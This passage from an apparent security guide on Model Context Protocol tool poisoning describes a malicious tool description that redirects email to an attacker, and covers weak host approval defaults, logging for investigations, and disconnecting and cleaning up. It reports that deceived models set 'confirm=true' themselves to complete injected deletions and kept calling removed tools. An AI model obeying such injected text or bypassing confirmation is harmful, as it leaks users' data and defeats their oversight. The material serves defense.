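The results don't carry over directly to the rule in `add`. The attacks came through tool results, and Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change tool definitions. AuthorityFlow uses those definitions to determine which sources to trust, so a malicious description might influence the check. Using ordinary code to compare the recipient with the user's words is cruder but doesn't have this weakness.

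### What hosts show by default

The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that clients "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server", to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks, and that they ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Both recommendations use "should", so a host can conform to the protocol without following either.

Of the four hosts that Li and Gao tested in 2025, only Cline showed arguments and results in full by default. The others collapsed each call until the user opened it. All four required confirmation by default, but each had an auto-run mode that skipped it.

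Cline no longer requires approval for ordinary MCP calls by default. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and agent libraries in their source code and found no approval step for these calls in 32 of them, including Cline and all 16 libraries. VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among the seven that do require approval. So even if Cline still shows the recipient in full, the user may see it only after the mail has been sent.

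Closed-source applications seem to ask for approval more often than open-source ones. Yao and colleagues paired each application with a sample of tools that can do lasting harm, including tools for sending messages. Across 25 open-source applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, lowered this to 47.5%. If the seven always asked, the figure would be 60.7% × 25/32 = 47.4%, so they apparently ask in nearly every case. However, Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for the closed-source products. Also, a prompt with collapsed arguments doesn't show the user where the mail is going.

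The email server could itself ask the user for confirmation through elicitation, a protocol feature that lets a server send the user a question through the host. Few servers do this. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of harmful tools in the official registry have no confirmation on the server's side. Some of the other tools only require the model to set a parameter such as `confirm=true`, which doesn't protect against a deceived model. In tests with five inexpensive models, one never attempted the deletion requested by the injected text. The other four set the parameter themselves and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts, although the injected text hadn't mentioned the parameter.

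Prompting more often has drawbacks. If every host asked about every tool not marked as safe, the share of pairs without approval would fall to 5.4%, but the hosts would also ask about 82.6% of the harmless tools in the sample, up from 32.5%. People get used to consent dialogs and stop reading them, according to earlier studies cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). That paper adds that a series of calls can do harm even when each one looks acceptable, for instance when an approved file goes to an approved recipient who shouldn't have that file. A host that prompts mainly when a call fails a check would ask less often and could tell the user what was wrong.

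### Records for reconstructing an incident

The protocol advises clients to log tool usage for audits but doesn't specify what the log should contain. A list of calls is not enough, because the tool that caused the harm may not be on it. An investigator needs the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The user's messages, kept apart from other text | Comparing each call with the request |
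| The tool name the model returned, and the configured server the host resolved it to, with its version or web address | Telling misrouting from shadowing |
| The complete arguments and the result | Finding a changed recipient |
| Every tool definition and server instruction in the context at each step | Finding a harmful description whose tool the agent never called |
| Each approval, with the text on the dialog | Establishing whether the user could have seen the problem |
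| The versions of the host and the model | Repeating the run |

The host can keep the log small by storing each tool definition once under its hash and logging only the hashes at each step. It should record which definitions were in the context, since progressive discovery may load a definition in one conversation and not in the next. Many logging systems remove personal data such as email addresses, which are the only evidence that an email was redirected. It is better to keep the addresses and restrict who can read the log.

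With a full record, an investigator can test what caused a wrong call. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes restoring the state just before the failure, changing one part of the history, letting the agent continue, and comparing the outcomes. Here the investigator would run the saved context many times with the description of `add` and many times without it, using a dummy email server. If the attacker's address appears often with the description and never without it, the description is the likely cause. This test works only while the same model is available.

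### Disconnecting the server

Someone who suspects a server should act before the investigation is complete, in this order:

1. Stop the agent, including scheduled tasks and sub-agents, and turn off auto-run.
2. Copy the logs, the saved conversations, the server's configuration entry and the definitions the host received. Asking the server for its definitions again is no substitute, because it may now return harmless ones.
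3. Delete the server from the configuration of every host that used it, and uninstall it if it ran locally. Remove any programs the agent wrote while the server was connected, unless someone has checked them.
4. Restart each host and confirm that the server's tools have gone from its list.
5. Delete saved approvals for the server, and don't give its name to a replacement. An old permission rule, or a call that the model copies from an old conversation, could otherwise apply to the new server.

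If the server ran on the user's machine without a sandbox, its code could have done anything the user can do, so the whole machine needs checking.

### Why the old conversation is still a risk

All four hosts that Li and Gao tested save past conversations and restore them when the user returns. In one experiment, the researchers removed a tool's server after the agent had used the tool successfully, then asked for the tool again in the same conversation. The tool was no longer in the list that the host sent to the model, but the earlier call was still in the history.

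Models often returned the missing tool anyway. On Cline this happened in all 15 runs across the three models. Windsurf had the lowest rate of the four hosts. The tool list and history were the same on every host, so Li and Gao think differences between the hosts' system prompts explain the result. None of the hosts checked whether the tool still existed before trying to run it.

Most calls to a removed server's tools fail. They are more dangerous in a host that ignores prefixes, as Cursor did, because they could reach another server's tool of the same name. Checking the tool name against the current list prevents both outcomes.

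The experiment shows that models can treat an old call as evidence that a tool is still available. It only suggests that they would also keep following a removed server's *instructions*, which Li and Gao didn't test. Hosts normally send a fresh tool list with each request, so the description of `add`, and the instructions in it, should disappear from the context once the server has gone, but its effects stay in the history. An earlier `send_email` call still contains the attacker's address, and the model may reuse it the next time the user writes to Maria. The history also contains the removed server's results, and the agent may have repeated the story about the proxy in its own messages.

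Some indirect evidence suggests that old text keeps its influence. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that agents often trust their history, so replayed parts of it can trigger outdated operations. The apparent source of the text may also matter. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* mentions an experiment that moved identical false claims between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. The model's rate of explicitly correcting the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An easy direct test would be to repeat the email attack, remove the server, continue the conversation and count how many messages still go to the attacker.

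### Cleaning up

Until someone runs that test, the safe course is to abandon every conversation in which the server was connected and start new ones. The user shouldn't ask the agent to summarise an old conversation for the new one, because the summary could contain the attacker's address or the false rule. Manually copying the few facts still needed takes longer but lets the user check them.

A new conversation doesn't help if the agent loads the same false information from its memory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, treats memory as a persistent attack surface and cites work in which malicious text in a knowledge database steered later answers. The user should search the agent's stored memory, and any instruction files it can edit, for the attacker's address, the removed tools' names and rules about how to use other tools. A note such as "mail to clients goes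 through the proxy" would look like a useful fact. If the memory is too large to read, restoring a copy from before the server was installed is safer. The user should also check the address book, since the agent may have saved the attacker's address under Maria's name.

After removing the server, the user should revoke its access at each service that granted it, because deleting the configuration entry doesn't cancel a token the server has already received. The user should also replace any password or key that appeared in an affected conversation. If the server ran locally, every credential in the host's configuration file and any SSH keys the server could read also need replacing. Credentials replaced before the server is removed may leak too.

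Some servers also give the agent a handle, a string that identifies something like an open browser session or a shopping cart. According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, handles outlive the connection, and on a server without authentication, anyone with the handle can use it. The user should close whatever those handles refer to.

The last step is to review past calls to the *trusted* tools, starting from the day the user connected the suspect server. If the log doesn't include the calls' arguments, the services' own records may supply them, such as the email account's sent folder, the database's audit log or the bank statement. Sorting sent mail by recipient makes it easy to spot an address that received messages meant for several people. The reviewer should also look for settings that keep working without the agent. If the agent created a forwarding rule in the mail account,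 the attacker will keep receiving copies of new messages until someone deletes the rule.
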